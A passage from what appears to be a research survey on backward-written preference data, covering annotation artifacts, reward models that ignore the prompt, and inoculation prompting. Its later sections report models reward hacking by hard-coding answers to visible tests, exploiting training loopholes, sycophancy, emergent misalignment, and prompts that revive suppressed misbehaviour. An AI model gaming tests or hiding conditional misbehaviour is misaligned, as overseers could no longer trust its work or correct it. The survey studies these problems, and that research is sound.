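L = L_DPO − γ log π(r | x, y_w preferred to y_l)

The weight γ sets how much the explanation counts. The chatbot learns to produce the explanation r when given the verdict, just as the other model produced it. It never has to use the explanation to reach a verdict, so the mismatch that harmed the reasoning students doesn't arise.

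Just and colleagues report that their method needed as little as a third of the data that ordinary DPO did. With equal amounts of data, it improved the win rate against the model before preference training by 8 to 9%, and it reduced the tendency toward long replies. When the explanations mentioned conciseness, the trained model's replies became much shorter. The model had evidently learned from the content of the explanations, which helps if they are true. A false explanation, such as one citing a reply's sources when the annotator preferred it for its warnings, could presumably change the model's behaviour just as easily.

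They also offer a theoretical argument that explanations reduce the amount of data needed if they predict the label well. But an explanation that only names the winner would meet this condition, just as it would pass the consistency filters above. The argument also concerns a model that reads the explanation and then predicts the label, while the loss above trains a model to read the label and then write the explanation. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theory does. The added term also trains the chatbot to defend whichever reply the label favours, with no examples in which it should dispute the label.

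## Do models trained on such data follow the criterion or a shortcut?

A model trained to judge replies by a stated criterion can score well without using it if something else in the examples predicts the label. The clearest precedent comes from data that people wrote backward, before language models could do so.

### Sentences written to fit a label

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction). For the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis to fit each label, so the label was fixed before the hypothesis was written.

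Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. Nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a premise without reading the premise, but the classifier chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later corpus built the same way from more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for guessing the most common label.

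The workers had found quick ways to produce each kind of sentence. To write something true, they swapped specific words for general ones, so "animal", "outdoors" and "at least" became signs of entailment. For something that might be true, they added a detail or a reason, with words like "tall", "favorite" or "because". For something false, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the scene were asleep. Length was also a clue to the label, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns *annotation artifacts* and trace some of them to the workers' instructions, where the sample contradiction for the two dogs was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

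The fault is in how often certain words appear with certain labels, which doesn't make any single example wrong. A reviewer who checks examples one at a time will therefore approve them all.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat guessing on six. The gain was 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI, the two datasets where people wrote hypotheses for given labels. It was between 0 and 6.5 points on five datasets where people labelled existing sentence pairs. We would expect this pattern if writing a hypothesis to fit a label leaves traces that labelling afterward does not. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the model also gained 21 points on a dataset that a program converted from another task's annotations. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction.

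### When a language model writes the sentences

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. They trained two classifiers on the resulting hypotheses. One was BERT, a small language model, and the other was a simpler classifier that uses only which words appear. They also checked the labels of 300 pairs from each dataset by hand.

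| Writer of the hypotheses | BERT, hypothesis only | Word classifier, hypothesis only | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% | 64% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 80% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | 85% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 92% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate and also the easiest to predict without the premise. A developer who checked only label accuracy would have chosen the dataset with the strongest shortcut.

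The models repeated themselves far more than the workers did. An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), reports that "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. A classifier using only ten words could correctly label over 60% of the sentences from each language model, but it barely beat guessing on SNLI. Some of the giveaway words, such as "There" and "couch", came from the examples in the prompt.

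GPT-4 also seems to have used the workers' tricks, but more consistently. The BERT classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's sentences, even though it had not been trained on any of them. These models are old, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered. A newer model would probably vary its phrasing more. But a developer who has one model write 30,000 criteria from one prompt still relies on a single writer, while SNLI's hypotheses came from many people.

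### Having a shortcut and taking it

A model trained on data that contains a shortcut may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues argued that NLI models do. They called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. The best full NLI model they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model used the shortcut, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

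*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes a more direct test. It starts with examples that a classifier can label from part of the input, then edits the rest so that the correct label changes. Models trained on the full input still used the edited context, even when artifacts in the unedited part strongly favored a different label. A high score on partial input therefore shows that a model could ignore the context, but developers need a separate test to establish whether it does.

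*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that a low baseline score can also mislead, because some trivial patterns appear only when a model sees the whole input. In several SNLI examples, the premise mentions a camera, the hypothesis mentions a crying child, and the label is contradiction, presumably because people smile for cameras. Neither word alone determines the label, but a model could learn the combination without any inference.

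Deleting the easy examples doesn't fix the data. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the label is something other than contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing artifacts across the labels instead.

### Three partial-input baselines for preference data

The hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input baseline, a classifier that gets only part of the input. Three such baselines would be useful where a model has written criteria for labelled pairs of replies.

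| Baseline | What it sees | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion only | The criterion, without the replies | The wording of the criterion gives away the label |
| Responses only | The two replies, without the criterion | The winner is longer, tidier or simply better, so the criterion is unnecessary |
| Word overlap | How many words the criterion shares with each reply | The criterion repeats words from the winner |

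The responses-only baseline is the most important one for ordinary preference data, where every criterion supports the reply that annotators chose. On reversed pairs, such as the Reasonable Preference Reversal data, it can't score above 50%.

The criterion-only classifier is better used to predict whether the criterion supports the reply that the annotator chose than whether the first or second reply won. If the developer shuffles the order of the replies, a criterion can't indicate which one won unless it mentions a position. But a model asked to justify a rejected reply may write something odd, such as "The user wants an answer without supporting evidence". A judge could then learn to pick the generally better reply when the criterion sounds sensible and the other one when it sounds odd.

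Suppose a dataset includes every pair with both verdicts. A judge can tell sensible criteria from odd ones 90% of the time, and can tell which reply the annotator chose 75% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, it picks the reply that the criterion favours in

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%

of cases, where the second term counts the cases in which two errors cancel out. It never compares the criterion with the replies. Yet neither the criterion alone nor the replies alone would predict the winner better than chance, so this is a shortcut of the kind that only the full input reveals. It is less of a danger if a model writes both criteria before it writes the replies, because then neither criterion is an afterthought.

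Word overlap matters because a model that sees the winning reply while writing a criterion may borrow the reply's phrases. For the ibuprofen pair, it might write "The user wants to know how the drug does harm and who should avoid it", and a judge could pick reply B by matching words. The count of shared words needs adjusting for length, since a long reply shares more words with almost any criterion. Negated criteria are a good test for this shortcut, because one such as "The user doesn't want a list of people who should avoid the drug" shares words with B but favours A.

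### What researchers have measured so far

A search found no studies that ran the criterion-only or word-overlap baseline on generated criteria. Several studies have come close to the responses-only baseline by giving a judge the prompt and both replies but no criterion. The most telling result is from Pitis and colleagues, whose untrained reward model scored 89.4% on the Preference Collection without its criteria, which leaves very little room for the criteria to improve the score.

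*RubricBench* (2026) also tests judges without a rubric. GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.2% without one, close to chance, so the benchmark is a fair test of whether a judge can use a good rubric. Its results are weaker evidence about typical training data, where a judge can usually do well from general impressions of the replies.

*PaperGym* (2026) tests rubrics for research plans for "criterion leakage". A judge model reads the research question with its rubric and marks each criterion that someone could infer from the question alone. *PaperGym* treats a high rate as a flaw, since the question then reveals what the graders are looking for. For criteria written to fit a preference, a high rate would be mostly a good sign, because a judge could have stated those criteria before seeing the replies. A criterion that can't be inferred from the question may have come from the winning reply.

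Another simple measurement is how often a criterion applies at all. *PReMISE* (2026) reports that an average of only 3% of the criteria in the rubric from Auto-Rubric, an earlier method, applied to a given prompt in UltraFeedback, compared with 58% for PReMISE's own rubric. With a 20-item rubric, 3% is less than one criterion per prompt. If a judge still picks the right reply when almost none of its criteria apply, it must be relying mostly on something else.

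### Four replies and a prompt for each

These measurements concern the data. To see how reward models themselves respond when a preference changes, Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, kept the replies fixed and changed the prompt. They built the benchmark in five steps:

1. They took prompts from existing benchmarks for chat, writing, reasoning and safety.
2. A pool of seven language models wrote four replies to each prompt in different styles. A style sets five properties, such as formality and technicality, on five-point scales, and any two styles differ by at least eight points in total.
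3. A model read all four replies and wrote a new prompt for each one, designed to make that reply the only suitable choice.
4. Models wrote two paraphrases of every new prompt.
5. Two other models reviewed the results, a third settled disagreements, and Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% by hand.

In one case, the original question was what "armed robbery" means. The new prompt for a terse, formal reply is a request for a precise legal definition, and the one for a chatty, longer reply is a request for an explanation aimed at teenagers at a community safety workshop. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, each with 4 replies and 12 prompts.

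A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the same reply first, so it would be right for exactly one prompt in four. It would score exactly 50% on pairs of replies. No preference for length, polish or any other feature of the replies can raise these scores.

| Model | Picks the right reply of four | Picks the right reply of two | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
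| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 49.27% | 69.77% | 16.34% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.16% | 69.97% | 57.95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 46.75% | 67.83% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one at a time | 29.15% | 52.51% | 42.26% |
| A model that ignores the prompt | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The best of 24 model configurations scored 49.27%. A reward model would score about the same if it followed the prompt perfectly a third of the time and ignored it otherwise. Skywork's model did better on chat (56.1%) than on reasoning (42.0%), where replies have less room to differ in style.

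The paraphrase test is strict, because it requires the same order for all four replies under all three wordings. But consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, since a model that ignores the prompt gets a perfect score. Two chatbots trained with DPO, which Zhou and Li used as judges, were about as consistent as Skywork's model but picked the right reply only 30 to 31% of the time. Rewording a reply can also reverse a reward model's choice even when the meaning stays the same, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes.

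RMGAP is itself written backward, since a model was given the replies before it wrote each prompt. A prompt may repeat words from its reply, which would make the right choice too easy. It may also suit two of the replies, which would make a perfect score impossible. The 49% therefore reflects both the reward models' errors and the benchmark's, in unknown proportions.

We also can't tell from this result why reward models do badly. Most of them were trained on ordinary preference pairs, so the result shows that reward models follow criteria poorly in general, and we can't attribute that to backward-written criteria. To find the cause, someone would have to train the same reward model separately on each kind of data. Lee and colleagues used a similar approach when they changed only the prompt to trace the accuracy loss from answer-conditioned rationales.

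Reward models score far lower on RMGAP than the 97% that Jia and colleagues' small judge reached, but the judge's test was easier. It had only two replies to compare and an explicit criterion of a familiar kind. RMGAP's prompts often describe a situation from which the model must infer the user's preference, and GPT-4 Turbo also did worse on scenarios like these than on plain criteria. Reward models may be better at applying a standard than at working out which standard a user has in mind.

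Judges follow an explicit criterion less accurately when it conflicts with the choice they would have made without it. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that includes images and other media, first recorded each judge's choices without a criterion. When the criterion called for the opposite choice, accuracy was 26.32% lower for GPT-4o mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it called for the same choice. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because the same-choice cases are by definition ones the judge could get right without the criterion.

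### Rewards that barely depend on the prompt

Ordinary training does little to make a reward model use the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that the Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the gap between the preferred and rejected replies' rewards grows. Each pair of replies usually appears with only one prompt, so the model can widen the gap using features of the replies alone. When they tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong reward model, on its own training data with each prompt swapped for random others, the reward gaps stayed centred on their original values.

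Some preference between two irrelevant replies is reasonable, since one may still be better written. But if the gap hardly changes, the prompt contributed little to it in the first place. Mao and colleagues divide the gap into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part:

Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr₁(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr₂(y₁, y₂)

They choose the prompt-free part Δr₂ so that what remains favours neither reply on average:

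E[ σ( Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂) ) ] = 1/2

The prompt-free gap is B's average lead across the prompts that could have produced these two replies. Suppose the ibuprofen replies were equally likely to have come from a request for detail or a request for brevity. If a reward model puts B ahead by 2 points under "detailed" and behind by 1 point under "brief", the prompt-free gap is 0.5, and the prompt shifts B's lead by 1.5 points either way. If B leads by 2.0 and 1.6 instead, the prompt-free gap is 1.8, and the prompt shifts the lead by only 0.2. During training, Mao and colleagues update the model on pairs with small prompt-free gaps first and hold back the others. They report that this improves both the reward model and the chatbots trained with it.

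Later tests suggest that reward models use the prompt for only some of their judgments. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored replies with their real prompts and then with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Replies to the same question still received similar scores without the real prompt, so the replies alone must account for much of that pattern. But the correlation between the models' average score for a question and the average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and only −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction, so the models evidently needed the prompt to judge which questions got good answers.

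This comparison is between questions, but reward models usually have to choose between replies to the same question. Adding the same amount to every score for one question changes the comparison between questions but not the choice between replies. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also warn that the fixed instruction may be unlike anything the models saw in training.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives a firmer reason to doubt that current reward models ignore the prompt. It compares the scores a reward model gives the same reply under its original prompt and under a copy in which only the user's race or gender differs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model from the RMGAP table, scored replies higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender on its own scale. It can therefore detect a very small change in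 the prompt. This is unwelcome here because training a chatbot on such rewards would encourage it to tailor its answers to the user's race or gender.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. In synthetic preference data, the preferred and rejected replies often come from different models, so a recognizable style could predict the label, much as "swimming in a pool" did.

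### Predicting the prompt from the reply

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to make reward models depend more on the prompt. They assume that a reply has two independent causes: the intention behind the prompt, and everything else, such as a habit of writing at length or flattering the user. A good reward model should respond to the intention.

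Their method, CARP, resembles a backward model, since it predicts the prompt from the reply, though as a vector of numbers and not as text. They trained the predictor on 20,000 prompts with four replies each. Replies to one prompt share its intention but differ in style, so the predictor should learn to disregard the style. A reply with features u, written for a prompt with vector x, then gets the score

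s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²

where L and b are the predictor's learned parameters. A low score means that the reply makes its prompt easy to recover. The reward model trains with the loss

−log σ( r_c − r_r + k(s_c − s_r) )

where c marks the preferred reply, r marks the rejected one when it is a subscript, and k sets the strength of the new term. If the preferred reply fits the prompt better, the new term is negative, and the model has to widen the gap in rewards to compensate. If it fits worse, the term is positive and the pair has less influence.

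The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds training examples designed to break the link between artifacts and labels.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Weighted average | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

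Most of the gain comes from reasoning and hard chat. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, CARP raised the weighted average from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%. CARP lowered safety scores at both sizes, because a proper refusal departs from the harmful request. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by switching off the new term when the preferred reply fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

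Another test used good replies rewritten to isolate single features. Given two long versions of a reply, one on topic and one slightly off topic, the ordinary 9B reward model chose the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, and CARP's model chose it 64.2% of the time. When the two versions differed only in length, the ordinary model chose one length in about three-quarters of cases, while CARP's model chose the two lengths about equally often. These figures cover only the helpfulness part of a 300-pair sample, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

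CARP mainly rewards staying on topic, which is a weaker requirement than following a criterion. Both ibuprofen replies are on topic, whether the user wants a short answer or a full one. When a user asks for brevity, length is part of the intention, so the assumption of independent causes also fails. A reward model that has learned to disregard length might handle that request worse. Lu and colleagues did not test their reward model with reversed criteria.

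## How does an instruction added afterward change what the model generalizes?

CARP is meant to make a reward model depend on the prompt by changing the training loss. Developers can also change the prompts. In inoculation prompting, they keep every response in a flawed dataset, rewrite the instructions to ask for the flaw, and drop that request when they use the model. Researchers can use this method to test the effect of backward-written instructions directly, by training two models on the same responses and changing only the instructions.

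The earlier derivation from Bayes' rule covers only instructions like those in the training data. If every training instruction requests the flaw, the data contain no information about how to respond when nobody requests it, so the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts depends on how it generalizes.

### The same code under two requests

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that adds up the digits of a number. The prompt includes one test, which checks that the function returns 6 when given 123. The training response is a function that returns 6 for every input. This is reward hacking, which means earning a good grade without doing the task.

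A model trained on hard-coded functions paired with neutral requests learns to hard-code answers to ordinary coding problems. If the developer adds a sentence to the request saying that the code should pass the given test and fail on everything else, the same function becomes what the user asked for, and a model that follows instructions might have written it anyway. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Inoculation Prompting* that training therefore puts less pressure on the model to hard-code by default.

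They sketch the idea as a formula. Let T(M, C) be how often model M shows a trait in context C. Then

T(M₁, C₀) = T(M₀, C₀) + k [ T\* − T(M₀, C_s) ]

Here M₀ and M₁ are the model before and after training, C₀ is the ordinary prompt, C_s is the prompt with the added request, and T\* is how often the training responses show the trait. The factor k is the fraction of the change under C_s that carries over to C₀.

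Suppose the original model hard-codes 5% of its solutions on ordinary requests and 80% when explicitly asked to, every training response is hard-coded, and k is 0.5. Training with the added request can raise the rate under that request by only 20 points, so the rate on ordinary requests rises by 10 points, to 15%. Training with the neutral request raises the rate on ordinary requests to 100%, because the training and test prompts are then the same.

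### Four flawed datasets

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned small models on data that taught a useful skill together with a flaw.

| Model | Skill | Flaw in the responses | Added request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B base | Solving Python problems | Code that passes only the visible test | Write such code |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Scoring restaurant reviews | High scores whenever a review mentions ambiance | Expect higher scores for ambiance |
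| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Praise for, and agreement with, a user who is always right | Treat the user's solution as correct |
| Qwen2 7B base | Persuasive replies on Reddit | Toxicity | Write a mean reply |

On the coding task, training with any of the inoculation prompts worked better than ordinary training followed by asking for a general solution at test time. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, although it had trained only on hard-coded ones. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. On the review task, the researchers reversed the correlation with ambiance in the test data, and the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the flawed training data.

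Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding the language C# or expecting higher scores for reviews about shoe size, worked much worse. The difference between training and test prompts therefore can't explain most of the effect here.

The request also had to match the flaw it was meant to reduce. In the divisor data, requests for praise made the model praise mistaken users less but left it at least as likely to agree with them. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

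### Capital letters without Spanish

In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote all the solutions to a set of school mathematics problems in Spanish and capital letters. They then trained models on these solutions with different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B answered new questions when the test prompt was only an instruction to be concise.

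| System prompt in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The neutral model mostly showed both traits together. Each of the other two kept the trait that its training prompt had not mentioned, producing combinations absent from the training responses. The effect still depended on the test prompt, and the 75% fell to 35% under a plain helpful-assistant prompt.

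Emergent misalignment is a harder case, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause this in GPT-4.1, and the misalignment fell sharply in all three. For insecure code, a prompt describing subtle errors in the model's code also worked. A similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar advantage over placebos in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, where strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

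The inoculated GPT-4.1 still wrote insecure code without being asked to. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the prompt targeted the broad misalignment and not the coding habit. This explanation fits what happened with praise and agreement in the divisor data.

A particular word in the added instruction sometimes seems to matter more than the instruction's meaning. In one experiment, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Adding a prompt about loving owls to the training data prevented this increase, and so did adding one about hating owls. A prompt about loving birds did not prevent it.

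### Less to learn, or a fixed cue?

If the proposed mechanism is right, prompts that elicit more of the flaw before training should protect better against it during training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four of five cases. In the fifth, Qwen2 base on the coding task, none of the prompts made the original model hard-code anything, yet several still worked as inoculation prompts. The formula can explain this only if k is low.

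Tan and colleagues tested the mechanism by giving a prompt a new meaning. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on more German responses. When those responses came with a helpful-assistant prompt, the model began to answer in German as Bob. When they came with "You are Alice", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. The model already answered in German as Alice, so it had little to learn. In a similar experiment with capital letters, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

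A rival explanation is that a model can link whatever it learns to any prompt that is always present in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. They repeated seven inoculation experiments with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus or a persona who designs perfume. In five of the seven, at least some irrelevant prompts noticeably suppressed a trait. On Spanish and capitals they had the opposite effect, and the Python results were inconclusive.

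The two explanations correspond to the two factors on the right side of the formula. An irrelevant prompt leaves T(M₀, C_s) at 5% but can lower k. With k at 0.5, hard-coding on ordinary requests would rise to 52.5%, roughly half of what neutral training produces. Any useful skill in the same data would also lose half its gain. A true inoculation prompt, by contrast, should mainly affect the trait it names.

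Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with up to thousands of rephrasings, so that no exact wording could act as the cue. This usually restored at least some of the wanted trait, but it often brought back the unwanted one as well. For insecure code, rephrasing entirely removed the protection against emergent misalignment. They used fairly weak models and one training run per setting. They still think inoculation is mostly genuine when it works well, and the placebo results support this view. But the size of the fixed-prompt effect seems to vary so much between experiments that a study without an irrelevant-prompt control provides little evidence about the mechanism.

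They also point out that a request can elicit too much of the training response. If asking for test-specific code already produces the complete response, the training loss can barely fall, and the model learns neither the flaw nor the skill.

### Bringing the behaviour back

Anyone who makes a request that a trait is tied to can still elicit the trait. Tan and colleagues could bring misalignment back with the prompt "You are evil", as expected, but also with "You write secure code".

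In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such triggers systematically. In one of their datasets, users openly ask for the same insecure code as before, for instance as teaching material. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar note about preparing a class. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

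In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that match Hitler's biography without naming him. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the dataset's answer format. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it rarely called itself Hitler without a system prompt. It did so almost every time when given that same prompt, and often when given "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, far fewer prompts triggered the behavior, so these rates are not typical of the method.

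The triggers may be weaker when the model writes its own training responses. Dubiński and colleagues prompted models for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on those answers with the same request in the prompt. When the request was repeated at test time, about 12% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own responses, compared with about 22% if it had trained on responses written by Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1 assigned higher probability to its own responses, which fits the idea that inoculation works by leaving the model less to learn. Using self-written responses also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

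In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English request with a new token that users cannot type, and remove the token before deployment. In the settings where the test was informative, models trained with an English inoculation request gave misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time when that request was typed. With the new token, the figure was at most 8%. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and optimized prompts could still bring back some of the behaviour in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour without deleting it. A special token can also have unintended triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that models often still gave misaligned answers when the request was negated or the token was replaced with English synonyms.

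### Generating under one prompt and training under another

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses during training, so a request to misbehave affects which responses can be rewarded. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models that exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of attempts while an inoculation prompt was present, and almost never after it was removed.

Other results are less clear-cut. Africa and Holmes cite Wong and colleagues (2026) for the finding that inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the hacking rate was 49.8% under the training system prompt when nothing was done to prevent it. With inoculation, it ranged from 23.3% to 45.1% across four test prompts, with wide margins of error.

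The most favourable figure comes from Anthropic's own training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%. That figure covers only the broad misalignment that follows from hacking, and a method could prevent much of it while the model continues to hack.

In recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and then trains on those answers under a prompt that permits it. For the digit function, the model might be asked for a general solution when generating answers, and told during training that only the visible test matters. Most of the answers would be better behaved than those the second prompt would have produced, so T\* is below T(M₀, C_s) and the bracket in the formula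 is negative. Training should therefore reduce hard-coding on ordinary prompts as well, provided the reward doesn't select the few hacked answers too strongly. Tan and colleagues describe Azarbal and colleagues' results as evidence that the approach can reduce exploitation of badly specified tasks.

### Describing the grader

An added instruction can also describe how someone will judge the response. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), each training prompt describes the evaluator, including its flaws. At test time, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data.

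Harris and colleagues ran two small experiments. In the first, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The training examples had correct labels for the slant, shuffled labels or no labels. At test time, the label was "UNBIASED". The model gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time after training with correct labels, 49.4% with shuffled labels and 49.8% with none, so the labels helped only when they were true of the responses. The original model scored 82.0% when given the same instruction to be unbiased, which means correct labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by training without labels. The grader was also from the same model family as the model that wrote the training responses.

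In the second experiment, reinforcement learning trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the label gave its value. With a label of zero at test time, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with about 48% for both controls. Three of the nine runs failed to improve. The zero label was also only a modest step beyond the training data, because training already rewarded honesty more whenever s was below 1.

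### Keeping the wanted trait

Removing a flaw doesn't teach the behaviour that should replace it. In the original divisor data, the user was always right, so the responses never showed how to correct a mistake. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt that task and found that inoculated models rarely gave a genuine correction.

Inoculation can also suppress a trait the developer wants to keep. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues wanted the model to learn empathy but not playfulness. They trained it on responses that had both traits, with an instruction that requested only playfulness. The model became neither playful nor empathetic by default. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the request for playfulness also accounted for the empathy. The method worked well when the wanted trait was playfulness and the unwanted one was brevity.

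Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address both problems with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In their main experiments, clean examples make up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeat them until they make up 25% of training. They pair these examples with varied prompts that don't request the unwanted trait, including some that forbid it. The other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

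Across six pairs of traits, models trained with this stratified version kept more of the wanted trait on average than models trained with ordinary inoculation, and showed less of the unwanted trait under prompts that didn't ask for it. Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the gain, because a control that repeated the same examples equally often, but always under the inoculation prompt, did better than ordinary inoculation and worse than the stratified version. The clean examples give the model evidence about how to respond when nobody has asked for the unwanted trait, which inoculated data lack.

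Mistakenly sorting flawed responses under ordinary prompts substantially increased the unwanted trait, while mistakenly sorting clean responses under the inoculation prompt did little harm. The second error even weakened the inoculation prompt as a trigger. As Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the flawed responses under that prompt with clean ones, the unwanted trait under it fell roughly in proportion.

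### Which traits should an ordinary instruction mention?

A backward model also determines which features of a response the instruction mentions, even if its prompt doesn't address this. The ibuprofen reply, for example, has 400 words and four links. If the backward model writes "Is daily ibuprofen safe for back pain?", the trained model learns to answer plain questions at length and with links. If it writes "Explain in detail, with sources, whether daily ibuprofen is safe", the trained model learns to include both features when asked for them, and should include them less often when answering plain questions. Naming a trait in the instruction ties it to the request instead of leaving it to become a default. The same should hold for the goals written in hindsight relabeling and the constraints added by constraint back-translation.

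This is an inference, because the experiments above used deliberate requests for known traits, and none tested the traits an ordinary backward model happens to include in its instructions. The effect could well be weaker in ordinary data, because backward-written instructions vary from one example to the next, and Riché and Warncke found that varying the request often weakened the suppression. But the requests for insecure teaching material also varied, and GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Tan and colleagues also cite a case study by Azarbal and colleagues in which removing explanatory context from the training data increased reward hacking.

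If the inference holds, a fuller instruction isn't always better. As noted earlier, the instruction shouldn't give away the kidney risk, which a good answer mentions unasked. But it should mention the four links, because they may suit only some users. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who is unsure whether a response contains a flaw, such as hard-coded tests, should name the flaw in the instruction, since naming an absent flaw does little harm. This advice doesn't extend to ordinary constraints such as word limits, because there the developer wants the model's behaviour to depend strongly on the request.

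## Which checks show that a criterion explains a preference and does not merely fit it?

An instruction can name any trait of the response, but a criterion should be a reason that one reply is better than the other. Rereading the pair can't establish this, so a developer needs new evidence, such as fresh replies, edited replies, other labelled pairs, or a criterion from a model that never saw the label.

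### Starting from the criterion

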